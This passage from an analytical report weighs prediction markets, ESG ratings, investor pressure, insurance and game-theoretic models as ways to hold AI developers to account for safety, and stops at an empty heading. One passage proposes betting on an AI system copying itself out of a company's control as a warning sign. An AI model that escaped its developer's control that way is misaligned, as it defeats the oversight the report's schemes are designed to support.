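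The usual reply is that some exchanges pay interest on the money in open bets. If the exchange pays the full 4%, the trader loses nothing by waiting and will pay 98 cents, so the error disappears. If it pays 3%, the five-year price can still be about 7 cents. Interest can therefore solve most of the problem if it keeps up with what traders could earn elsewhere and they trust the exchange to still exist in five years.

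It does nothing about the gap between buying and selling prices. In Polymarket's valuation question, the site showed a 7% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. But betting on that outcome cost 11.1 cents, and betting against it cost 96.8 cents, which amounts to selling at 3.2. Anyone who believed the chance was between about 3% and 11% had no reason to trade. That is precise enough for a valuation, but a gap that size could decide the whole score if the question were about a disaster that would kill thousands of people.

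Prediction markets can't measure very small probabilities. Polymarket quotes prices in tenths of a cent, but a one-in-a-million chance of winning a dollar is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent.

### Bets nobody could collect

Market prices understate the risk of the worst disasters. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system kills nearly everyone. Even a trader who is sure this will happen has no reason to buy the contract, because there would be no exchange left to pay out and nothing to spend the dollar on. People who bet against the disaster win in every future in which anyone gets paid. The price will therefore be close to zero whether informed people put the chance at 1% or 50%.

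A smaller catastrophe can have some of the same effect. If a trader sees a 10% risk of an attack on the financial system, but expects only a one-in-five chance of being paid after one, a contract that pays $1 if the attack happens is worth 2 cents to that trader rather than 10. A score built from such prices could exaggerate the danger of a survivable accident and leave out most of the danger of an unsurvivable one.

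Two people who disagree can get around this if the sceptic pays the pessimist $100 today and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if the world is still there. At 4% interest, the repayment on an ordinary $100 loan would be $148, so a pessimist who agrees to repay $200 is acting as if the chance of survival were no better than 74%. This works only if the sceptic trusts the pessimist to repay the money in ten years. The bet also doesn't show which company is dangerous.

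The organisers could instead take bets on warning signs, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's control or an official inquiry finding serious negligence. Traders would survive these events and could collect their winnings. But someone would still have to judge how much each warning sign raises the chance of the final disaster, and no later event would show whether that judgement was right.

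### When a price measures the wrong thing

A chip maker deciding whether to cut off a developer wants to know how much difference this would make. Under futarchy, it would compare two conditional prices, one if it cuts the developer off and one if it doesn't. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that such prices show correlation, not causation.

Suppose traders expect Tesla's share price to be lower if the board fires Elon Musk than if it keeps him. They may believe that firing him would hurt the company. Or they may just believe that boards fire chief executives when things are going badly. Or they may suspect that the chair has come to hate Musk, and that a firing would confirm it and be followed by other attempts to ruin him. In the last two cases, the board would be wrong to treat the lower expected price as a reason to keep Musk.

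The same thing can happen with chips. Suppose traders think a developer is equally likely to be reckless or careful. A reckless developer has a 6% chance of enabling an attack if it keeps receiving chips and a 3% chance if it doesn't. For a careful developer, the chances are 1% and 0.5%. Cutting off the chips halves the danger in both cases. But if the chip maker will inspect the developer first and cut it off only if it proves reckless, bets that count only if the chips stop are worth 3 cents, and bets that count only if they continue are worth 1 cent. Judging by those prices, cutting off the developer would appear to triple the danger.

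This also spoils the earlier idea of making bets conditional on suppliers continuing to trade. The average danger with chips is 3.5%, but the price is 1 cent because traders know they will get their money back if the inspection goes badly.

A company cannot easily use prediction market prices to show that caution reduces harm. Developers tend to delay a model when its tests look bad, so traders would rightly expect more accidents from delayed models than from others, even if every delay made the model safer.

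Critics have made versions of this argument for years. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a society that adopts futarchy and makes the wrong decision because of it, and Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) compares conditional markets to observational studies. The 2025 essay adds that letting the market make the decision doesn't help, and uses two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for both, and the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other.

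Coin A is the better choice given what people know at the start, but a bet on coin B is more attractive. If other traders find out that B always lands heads, they will push up its price, the organisers will flip it, and someone who paid 80 cents early on will gain 20 cents. If they find out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the early buyer will get the 80 cents back. Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can fix this as long as the exchange cancels bets when the price is too low.

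Bolton Bailey then ran the coin market with real traders and told them the truth about coin B a day before the close. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's account, in which everyone knew at the start that coin A was the better bet but still priced coin B far above it. The prices were right by the close.

Hanson agrees that the bias is real, and he has discussed it since 1999. He thinks it arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He would avoid it by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the time of a decision just before making it. Making some decisions at random would also work. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a market just before each possible date and include the option to wait.

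The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Dynomight accepts that fixes exist but says they all have drawbacks. Hanson's remedies suit a single vote on a known day, but they suit a reputational score much less well, because hundreds of suppliers, investors and customers would consult it at different times, and news about an AI company can arrive at any time. Making some decisions at random would improve the statistics, but few chip makers would cut off customers that way.

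The objection matters less for the simplest use of a score. A pension fund that only wants to avoid companies likely to cause a disaster needs a good forecast, and correlation is enough for that. But the fund would be wrong to assume that selling the shares will make the disaster less likely.

### Pushing the price

If a score could cost a company its chip supply, people would try to manipulate it. Economists disagree about whether they would succeed.

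*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants to make a profit but also wants the price to be close to a target. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for the average manipulation they expect, so that average has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulation gives informed traders more bad bets to profit from, so they gather more information, and the price can become more accurate on average. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson says that two laboratory experiments confirmed the model's predictions.

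The argument relies on manipulators trading without regard to the facts, which is hard to believe of an AI company. The company usually knows more about its own test results than anyone else, and it has the most reason to manipulate the price when they are bad. Outsiders who see someone betting heavily on the company's safety cannot tell whether the bettor is confident or hiding bad results.

In another laboratory study, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues had outsiders forecast an asset's value from its price alone, much as a supplier would read a score. The prices captured only part of what the traders knew but still improved the outsiders' forecasts considerably. When the experimenters gave some traders a stake in those forecasts, these traders tried to mislead the outsiders.

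Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation on markets that people were already using. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no questions on Manifold to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

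The bets opened a gap of about 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups. If other traders had fully corrected the price, the gap would have closed.

| Time since the bet | Gap between the groups | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days, questions still open | 5.9 points | 41% |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where they could look up an independent forecast, and 23% on other questions, though this second difference could more easily be due to chance. These differences fit Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that traders partly treat the price as evidence, so some of them believe a false price.

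These markets were cheap to move because the experimenters left out any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2 in donations to charity. They later repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, pushing prices by 4 points for an average of $15.72. Other traders undid more of the push than in the first test, but a clear gap remained after six days. Nobody has run the same experiment on the largest exchanges. Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a push of a given size could last longer there, because it costs more to reverse.

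The cost limit also removed many questions with prices near 0% or 100%, which matter most for disasters. The pricing rule in the model suggests that their prices are easier to distort. An automated dealer holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price so that the product of the two stocks stays constant. Suppose the dealer holds 7,000 "yes" shares and 143 "no" shares in a bet on a major attack, which gives a "yes" price of 2%. A rival can raise it to 7% for about $131. Pushing it back to 2% takes about $3,355, because "no" shares cost between 93 and 98 cents each.

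Few people would bother to correct the price. If the true chance is 2%, a "no" share bought at 93 cents earns about 5% in total, or 1% a year on a five-year contract. A false alarm therefore costs little to create and earns traders little to correct, unless the exchange pays interest. If each percentage point of an attack's probability is worth 2,000 points, as in the example of Irresponsible AI, the rival would have taken 10,000 points off the company's score.

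### Disputes, insiders and companies that bet on themselves

Even a price that nobody has manipulated is useful only if people agree on what it refers to. In June 2026, Polymarket traders disputed the outcome of a $345 million market on peace with Iran. The governments had reached an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" one (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Holders of a crypto token vote to settle such disputes on Polymarket, and they may have bet on the outcome themselves. Traders who can't agree whether a peace deal is permanent will also struggle to agree whether an AI model gave an attacker "substantial" help. The question about Anthropic pausing its training has the same weakness, since the delay the company disclosed in November may or may not count as a pause.

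An exchange can also withdraw a contract. In October 2026, Polymarket withdrew one on a sexual-assault case at Cornell University after public objections. People had already traded more than $450,000 on it, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Pulls Cornell Case Contract After Public Objections* (2026). A market that took many bets on deaths and terrorist attacks would attract similar objections. An American plan for a Policy Analysis Market collapsed in 2003 amid fears that terrorists would use it to mislead people about their targets. However, Rasooly and Rozzi point out that it would not have taken bets on where or when attacks would happen.

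Insider trading is harder to judge, because an insider's bet usually makes the price more accurate. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes it as betting on an event to which the bettor has a connection. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Kalshi was looking into a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

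Banning insiders from a reputational market would shut out the people who know most about a company's safety work, but letting them trade is also dangerous. An engineer who discovers a serious flaw could buy contracts on an accident at 2 cents each and gain 98 cents on each if nobody fixed the flaw and it caused an accident. If enough people were selling, $10,000 would buy 500,000 contracts. These would pay $500,000 after an accident, so a holder able to cause one would have a motive to do so.

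The company could bet on either side. Betting that it will cause no accident would improve its score and, in most years, earn it a small profit. In the example with the automated dealer, a company that spent $3,355 to lower its price from 7% to 2% would get back about $3,487 if no attack happened. In a market a thousand times larger, it would tie up $3.4 million, which is very little if a better score protects a chip supply worth hundreds of millions. It would lose the stake after an attack, but that loss would be small compared with the damage to its business.

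If a company bet that it would cause an accident, the bet would work as insurance. The payout would arrive just as customers and suppliers left, reducing the loss that is supposed to make the company careful. The exchange could ban companies and their staff from trading, but it would also have to catch the investors, suppliers and friends who might trade on their behalf.

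## ESG ratings and pension funds: has investor pressure worked?

Rönn wants pension funds to be the first to act on reputational scores, and ESG ratings are the closest thing to such scores that anyone has tried at scale. By the end of 2021, investors managing more than $120 trillion had signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, promising to consider environmental, social and governance issues.

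### How agencies make an ESG rating

MSCI, the largest ESG rating agency, scores companies on 37 issues, such as carbon emissions, health and safety, and corruption. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) describes the method. For each issue, MSCI uses company reports, news and its own models to estimate how exposed a company is to a risk and how well it manages that risk. It gives more weight to issues it considers financially important, adds up the scores and compares the total with those of other companies in its industry. MSCI then converts the resulting number, from zero to ten, into one of seven grades from CCC to AAA.

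Unlike a reputational score, MSCI's ESG rating mainly measures risks to a company's finances, so harm to other people counts only if it is likely to cost the company money. MSCI also grades companies against others in their industry, so an oil company can get a better grade than a carmaker that does far less damage. Tesla has had a lower ESG score than Shell, which Rönn blames on how easily the scores can be manipulated, but grading within industries could give the same result without any manipulation.

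Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. A company therefore can't shop around for the ESG agency that offers it the best grade.

### Why the agencies disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. One agency could place a company in its top tenth while another rated it below average.

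To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gives each category. This let them split the disagreement into three parts.

| Source | Example | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
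| Weights | Both include lobbying, but one considers it more important | 6% |

With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. Agencies disagreed even about simple facts, such as whether the same person is both chair and chief executive, where the correlation between their assessments was only 0.59.

Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in companies and form a general impression of each. Another is that some agencies won't give a good score on any question that a company leaves unanswered, whatever its actual record. This is similar to Rönn's penalty for not disclosing information, and makes the ratings harder to interpret in the same way.

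Rönn's correlation figures are mostly right. His average of 54% for ESG ratings is correct, and his 94% to 96% for credit ratings matches CFA Institute's *ESG Ratings* (2021), which looked at more than 400 companies. Berg and colleagues found 99% for credit ratings using older data. Rönn's lowest ESG correlation, 13.9%, is well below any in Berg and colleagues' sample. It could come from a comparison that includes narrower scores, such as CFA Institute's, which includes one score for climate alone and another for how much a company discloses.

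His figures on weights are more misleading. He writes that Refinitiv gives greenhouse gas emissions a weight of 0.002 and Sustainalytics 0.048, a twenty-fourfold difference. These are statistical estimates from *Aggregate Confusion*, and the smaller one is indistinguishable from zero. *Aggregate Confusion* also estimates weights of 0.047 and 0.086 for greenhouse gas *policies*. When emissions and policies are counted together, the gap is less than threefold. The estimates support another of his complaints, that ratings reward promises over results, since both agencies seem to give policies more weight than emissions.

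Little has changed since. ICMA's *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026) still describes the correlation between providers as typically low.

### What betting would fix

Differences in the agencies' weights, which Rönn criticizes as arbitrary, explain only 6% of their disagreement. The better argument for bets is that they could reduce disagreement about measurement. Credit rating agencies agree so closely partly because they assess a clearly defined event, a borrower's failure to repay. Bets also have to specify an event, and a market would produce a single price instead of six agencies' separate opinions. Traders would also have a reason to look past a company's good reputation, because they could profit from correctly betting that a well-liked company was heading for trouble.

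Combining ESG ratings helps even when each one is poor. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that the ratings contain useful information despite the noise. If six agencies were measuring the same thing and made independent errors, an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings would imply that a single rating has a correlation of about 0.73 with the true value, and the average of all six about 0.94. The real gain is probably smaller, because agencies that rely on the same company reports will make some of the same mistakes.

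But somebody still has to choose the events that settle bets. A market that judges labour practices by counting court cases will give different results from one that uses staff turnover, just as the agencies disagree with each other. Participants also have to decide which harms to include. Weights could matter much more than in ESG ratings, where changing one weight rarely has much effect because the ratings average dozens of categories. Irresponsible AI's score had only three parts, so doubling one weight made it positive.

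However, investors may not need all the ratings to agree. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's helped explain which shares American ESG funds hold. The funds have in effect settled on a shared standard without anyone imposing it. But companies then know exactly which rating to manipulate.

### Whether a bad rating changes conduct

Until 2001, the rating agency KLD, now part of MSCI, mostly covered large American companies. It then added hundreds of smaller ones because they belonged to a stock index, not because of anything they had done. Chatterji and Toffel (2007), in *Shamed and Able*, used this expansion as a natural experiment. They followed 653 companies from 1999 to 2004 and compared those that KLD started rating with those it never rated. They counted a first rating as poor if it listed environmental concerns and no strengths.

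Companies with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions by 0.64 log points more than unrated companies did, or roughly 47% for a company that continues to emit. Their rate of penalties for breaking environmental rules fell by about 43% relative to unrated companies.

The improvement came from companies that polluted more per dollar of sales than was typical for their industry. Cleaner companies with poor ratings showed no detectable change. Chatterji and Toffel attribute this difference to the dirtier companies still having cheap ways to improve. Heavy polluters might have been due to improve anyway, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because they also improved more than unrated companies that were just as dirty for their industry. Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated*, a summary of the published study, adds that companies in highly regulated industries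 were more likely to improve, so regulators may deserve some of the credit.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found a weaker response to MSCI's ratings in a study of 4,679 rating changes at 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020. Downgraded companies improved their governance and upgraded ones let theirs weaken, but neither group changed how it managed environmental or social issues. They speculate that one reason is that governance reforms cost less. They contrast their result with a finding by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li that companies improve their environmental and social practices after bad press. Companies may find a specific scandal harder to ignore than a lower rating.

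If AI developers respond to poor scores in the same way, they would publish a policy or run an extra test long before giving up a shortcut worth $250 million.

Companies can also raise their ratings without improving their conduct. Bams and Kroft (2023) find that high ESG ratings are associated with promised improvements that have not appeared up to 15 years later. Investors who rely on the ratings end up with portfolios that are less sustainable than the market as a whole, while companies that inflate their ratings get cheaper capital. Research cited in *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) similarly finds that ESG funds buy more of a company's shares after a purely mechanical upgrade, with no change in the company's conduct. Betting on results would avoid some of this problem, but it would tie up money until the results are known, which could take 15 years.

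### What investors did after signing

Rönn cites the UN Principles for Responsible Investment as proof of pension funds' influence, saying that investors with 90% of the world's managed assets have committed to them. But signing requires little of investors. In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) compared signatories' portfolios with those of other institutions. Outside the United States, signatories held companies with better ESG scores. American signatories' holdings scored no better than those of non-signatories, and scored worse if the signatories had recently underperformed, served retail clients or signed late. The companies they bought did not improve afterwards. Kim and Yoon also found that American signatories' portfolios hardly differed from those of non-signatories.

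Noise in the ratings is unlikely to be the main reason no difference appeared between the two groups in the United States, because the same kind of ratings did show a difference elsewhere. Gibson Brandon and colleagues attribute the American result to commercial motives, a less mature ESG market, and uncertainty about whether American law lets a fund put anything ahead of its clients' returns.

Funds with an explicit ESG mandate do act on ratings, though slowly. Two years after MSCI downgrades a company, they own 13.1% less of it, according to Berg, Heeb and Kölbel. But the American funds in the study managed only $71 billion in 2020, less than a thousandth of what signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment managed. They held about 0.03% of the average company, so a 13.1% cut means selling about 0.004% of its shares.

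Pension funds have occasionally sold shares because of a rating. When the ratings firm KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over its labour and environmental practices in developing countries, the American pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of Coca-Cola stock, as Chatterji and Toffel recount. That was about 0.05% of the company's value, which was then roughly $100 billion.

### What selling shares does to a company

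When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others buy them. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued in 2021 that the refusal therefore has a negligible effect on the company's cost of capital. They also found that companies did not detectably change their investment after entering or leaving a leading ESG index.

A standard model of how investors spread their money shows why the effect might be so small. The investors who don't mind the company must hold more of it than they otherwise would, and they will do so only for a higher expected return. The company's cost of raising money from shareholders rises by

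*m* × *s* × *r* × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors demand for holding the stock market instead of safe bonds, *s* is the company's fraction of the market, and *q* is the fraction of money held by investors who refuse to own the company's stock. *r* is the variance in the company's returns that other stocks' returns can't account for, divided by the variance of the whole market's returns.

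Suppose *m* is 5%, the company makes up 2% of the market and *r* is 2.5. For a company that has raised $10 billion from shareholders, the results are:

| Share of money refusing | Rise in cost of capital | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 percentage points | $6 million |
| 50% | 0.25 percentage points | $25 million |
| 80% | 1 percentage point | $100 million |

In the earlier race between two developers, cutting safety work was worth $250 million. An extra $6 million a year, even forever, is worth only about $60 million today at a 10% discount rate, so refusal by a fifth of all investors would not deter the developer.

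The model assumes that the remaining investors readily buy whatever others sell, but some evidence suggests that prices move more than it predicts. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found that downgraded companies' shares returned 2.37% less than expected over the following year, even though ESG funds owned little of them. Steffen, in *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?*, reports that the interest margin on downgraded companies' loans rose by about 12.5% in the market where investors resell loans. On a $1 billion loan with a margin of two percentage points, that increase would add $2.5 million a year in interest, which the company would pay only when it next borrowed.

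It is less clear whether any of this changes what companies do. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no effect on capital spending, though they cite a study by Briere and Ramelli in which green companies invested more when demand for green assets was high. Davani (2024), in *The Power of ESG Labels*, finds that more ownership by ESG investors makes companies believe their capital is cheaper, while the cost implied by their share prices stays the same. A company might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

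The model fits private companies least well. A developer that needs $10 billion from a dozen investors can't assume that others will replace any who refuse, so a few refusals could hurt it badly. That makes venture funds and sovereign wealth funds more plausible anchors for a young AI company than pension funds that mostly buy listed shares.

### Voting instead of selling

An investor that sells its shares also gives up its votes, probably to a buyer who cares less about how the company behaves. Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on how investors influence companies in *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* They found good support for shareholder engagement, meaning voting and talking directly with management, but only partial support for moving money between companies. Engagement also avoids part of the anchor's problem, because a fund that keeps its shares keeps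 the returns.

Investor pressure works only if shareholders have power. Founders can keep control through shares that carry extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI spent their early years as private companies, so most pension funds had no shares to vote or sell.

In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for a proposal that Apple should report on its use of AI. The proposal won more than a third of the votes but failed. It was also only a request for information, whereas an anchor would have to penalise companies for poor safety records.

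Acting as an anchor has since become less attractive in the United States. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities within days. Some raters have also cut back. ERM's *Rate the Raters* (2025) reports that Moody's stopped producing its own ESG scores and that JUST Capital cut its data points from 236 to 85. There is still demand for such data, since ICMA's survey of investors who use it covered about $28 trillion in assets. But this is a bad time to start a reputational market that needs American pension funds to move first.

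### Suppliers that walk away, and the law on boycotts

Suppliers sometimes drop customers for harming other people. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub days after a *New York Times* column about videos of child sexual abuse on the site. Pornhub soon removed millions of videos from unverified users. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month, until it found another host.

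Reputation mattered in both cases, but neither the card companies nor Amazon acted on reputation alone. The card companies had reason to worry about illegal content, and Amazon said Parler had broken its contract by failing to remove violent posts. Both customers were also tiny compared with their suppliers, so dropping them cost far less revenue than dropping a leading AI developer would cost a chip maker.

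Refusing to deal with a customer is legally riskier when companies do it together. American companies can usually choose their own customers, but an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone can violate antitrust law, even if the reason is sympathetic. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and rejected the defence that copying was wrong. Courts now judge more joint refusals case by case, but chip makers that agreed to boycott a reckless developer would still be taking a serious risk.

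In Rönn's story, ASML presses its customer TSMC to drop Irresponsible AI, and the two reach an agreement. They are not competitors, so an American court would probably look at how the agreement affects competition instead of condemning it outright. Each company would be safer reading the public score and deciding alone. But a competition authority might see Rönn's penalty for trading with low scorers as itself an organised boycott.

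Investors also risk being sued when they put pressure on companies. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had jointly used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. The asset managers denied it, and in August 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead. Whoever wins, a lawsuit like this makes it expensive for an investor to act as an anchor in a reputational market.

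### Insurance and procurement

An insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to care about a company's safety that doesn't depend on conscience or on what anyone else does. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that insurers could charge careless AI companies more or refuse to cover them. They compare this to commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs. Insurance can protect even people who have no dealings with the company, if courts would make the company compensate them.

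The amount of cover limits how strongly premiums can discourage risk. Suppose Irresponsible AI has a policy that pays $1 billion after a major attack, and the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 4% a year. The insurer's expected cost rises by $30 million a year, and the premium should rise by about as much. For the increase to outweigh a shortcut worth $250 million within a year, the policy would have to cover more than $8.3 billion. Tomei and colleagues also point out that insurers can't easily assess opaque AI systems, and that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once.

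Large customers can instead make safety standards a condition of their contracts. A government or bank that buys AI systems has its own reasons to want them safe, and it can require tests and audits without waiting for other buyers to care. But the contract will mainly protect the buyer, so a developer could meet every condition and still endanger people who have no contract with it.

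## Models and experiments of an AI race watched by the public

Investors, insurers and customers can punish a careless AI developer only if they know it is careless, and finding out costs money. Several researchers have used game theory to study what happens when people rely on the media for this information. Their models are much simpler than a reputational market, but they help show how accurate a public score would have to be and how many people would have to act on it.

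### How many people have to listen

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers and users. In each round, one user meets one developer, which has made either an unsafe product or a safe one at extra cost. The developer gains whenever the user adopts the product. The user gains from adopting a safe product, but loses more than that from adopting an unsafe one.

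Users can't tell which products are safe, so each follows one of four rules. They can always adopt, never adopt, follow bad media whose recommendations are no better than a coin toss, or pay for good media that are right with probability *q*. Let *b* be the developer's gain from an adoption and *c* the extra cost of safety. The developer then earns, on average:

| The user's rule | Safe developer | Unsafe developer | Advantage of safety |
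|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | −*c* | 0 | −*c* |
| Always adopt | *b* − *c* | *b* | −*c* |
| Follow bad media | 0.5*b* − *c* | 0.5*b* | −*c* |
| Follow good media | *qb* − *c* | (1 − *q*)*b* | (2*q* − 1)*b* − *c* |

Only the users who follow good media treat safe and unsafe developers differently. If they make up a share *x* of all users, safe development pays when

*x* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

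If good media are right 80% of the time, an adoption is worth 4 to the developer and safety costs 1, then safety pays only when *x* × 0.6 × 4 exceeds 1, where *x* is the share of users who follow good media. That share must be more than about 42%. If accuracy falls to 70%, it rises to 62.5%. At 60%, safety doesn't pay even if all users follow good media, because the reports turn them away from 40% of safe products, compared with 60% of unsafe ones.

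Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give the example of Google's AI search feature, which in 2024 suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread, and Google improved the feature. Anyone could see that the answer was wrong, but reporters would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had properly tested a model for dangerous abilities. So *q* would probably be lower for the failures that matter most.

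### Why success undermines itself

Users also have to decide whether good media are worth paying for. Suppose a safe product is worth 4 to a user, an unsafe one costs the user 8, and reports that are 80% accurate cost 0.5. The best rule depends on how many products are safe:

| Share of products that are safe | Never adopt | Always adopt | Follow good media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | **0** | −4.4 | −0.7 |
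| 60% | 0 | −0.8 | **+0.8** |
| 90% | 0 | **+2.8** | +2.2 |

Paying for media reports is the best choice for users only when between about 44% and 82% of products are safe. Above 82%, users do better to adopt everything, because they save the price of the reports and no longer miss safe products that the media wrongly warn against. But once fewer than 42% of users follow good media, developers earn more by cutting safety. Unsafe products then return, and the reports become worth buying again. In the simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, users and developers could repeat this cycle indefinitely, and the model has no stable state in which every developer is safe and every user adopts.

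A reputational score would be free to read, so price would not deter users, but false alarms still could. If free reports were still only 80% accurate, users would ignore them once more than 89% of products were safe. A free score would always be worth following only if it never raised a false alarm.

Good media can't easily fix a market in which most products are unsafe. When fewer than 44% of products are safe, people who pay for reports do worse than people who avoid AI altogether, so nobody buys the reports and developers have no reason to improve. With one set of parameter values, a population that started with half its developers safe went into the cycle, while one that started with 45% safe ended with every developer unsafe and no users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points with other parameter values, and 38.6% ended in this collapse.

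The collapse may be less permanent than it appears from that figure. A second set of simulations used small populations whose members occasionally tried a new strategy at random. There, the same kind of market recovered even when it started with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. A few curious users and careful developers could therefore be enough to restart trust, at least if mistakes are survivable.

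Cooperation required more accurate reports when safety cost developers more or the reports cost users more. With reports that were 90% accurate, cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 60% of what the developer gained from an adoption, or once the reports cost users almost as much as they gained from a safe product.

### Adding a race and a bystander

Cutting safety saves a developer money in this model, but it doesn't bring the product to market any sooner. A race adds the gain from arriving first, *g*, to the right-hand side of the condition:

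*x* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c* + *g*

With the earlier figures, a gain of 1 raises the share of users who must follow good media from 42% to 83%. If the gain exceeds 1.4, a developer does better by being unsafe even when every user follows good media. An audience large enough to keep ordinary software safe could easily be too small to restrain a developer that expects to win a whole market.

The model also assumes that unsafe products hurt the people who use them. If an unsafe product served its user as well as a safe one and hurt only strangers, a user who always adopted would earn 4 every time. Reports would cost money and sometimes put the user off a useful product, so no self-interested user would follow them, however accurate they were. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to wider society, such as biased decisions about minority groups. The model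 also limits each user to one source and does not account for media bias.

Rönn's penalty for trading with low scorers is meant to fill this gap by giving buyers their own reputation to protect. The model can't show whether that would work, because nobody in it judges the users.

### Media and regulators together

Many of the same researchers had already built a larger model with regulators in it. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, also treat the media as players who can investigate properly or just guess. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses some from a wrong one. Investigating pays when

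*s* × *w* × *r* > *k*

where *s* is the share of users who follow recommendations, *w* the chance that a guess is wrong, *r* the difference in reputation between being right and being wrong, and *k* the cost of investigating. If everyone listens, guesses are wrong half the time and an investigation costs 5, then *r* must exceed 10.

The model keeps *w* fixed, but *w* would probably fall as products improved. If nine products in ten were safe, a lazy commentator who called everything safe would be wrong only 10% of the time, and *r* would have to exceed 50. So the media could lose interest in careful work for much the same reason as the users.

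Regulators' behavior depends on whom the media investigate. In the main example, a regulator's payoff rises by 4 whenever a user adopts a product, for instance through taxes on sales, and falls by 0.5 when it regulates properly.

- If the media accurately report on developers, users adopt the safe products whether or not the regulator does its job. The regulator saves 0.5 by doing nothing, so it stops regulating. Developers stay safe because they would otherwise lose their customers.
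- If the media accurately report on regulators, users adopt only when the regulator is working. The regulator then earns 3.5 by working and nothing by slacking. Developers stay safe because the fine for an unsafe product, 1.5, exceeds the cost of safety, 0.5.

The second arrangement fails if proper regulation costs 5, because the regulator would lose money. Under the first, a good public score could persuade a government that it no longer needs inspectors. Nobody would then be left to restrain developers if the score became inaccurate or people stopped reading it. That would be especially bad for third parties, who depend on regulators more than customers do.

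Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. Each player received a description of the situation and a list of payoffs, then chose once between two options without talking to the others. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and users nearly always adopted the technology. Developers mostly chose safety when commentators were investigating them, and apparently did so less when commentators were investigating regulators.

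The clearest disagreement with the theory was that regulators mostly did nothing even when the media were investigating them, although the equations predict that they would do their job. The players made only one choice, from a table of sixteen outcomes, so they had no past conduct to be judged on and no future reputation to protect. The results are evidence about how two AI models from 2024 respond to a payoff table, but only very weak evidence about how regulators or companies would behave.

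### What people did in a race for money

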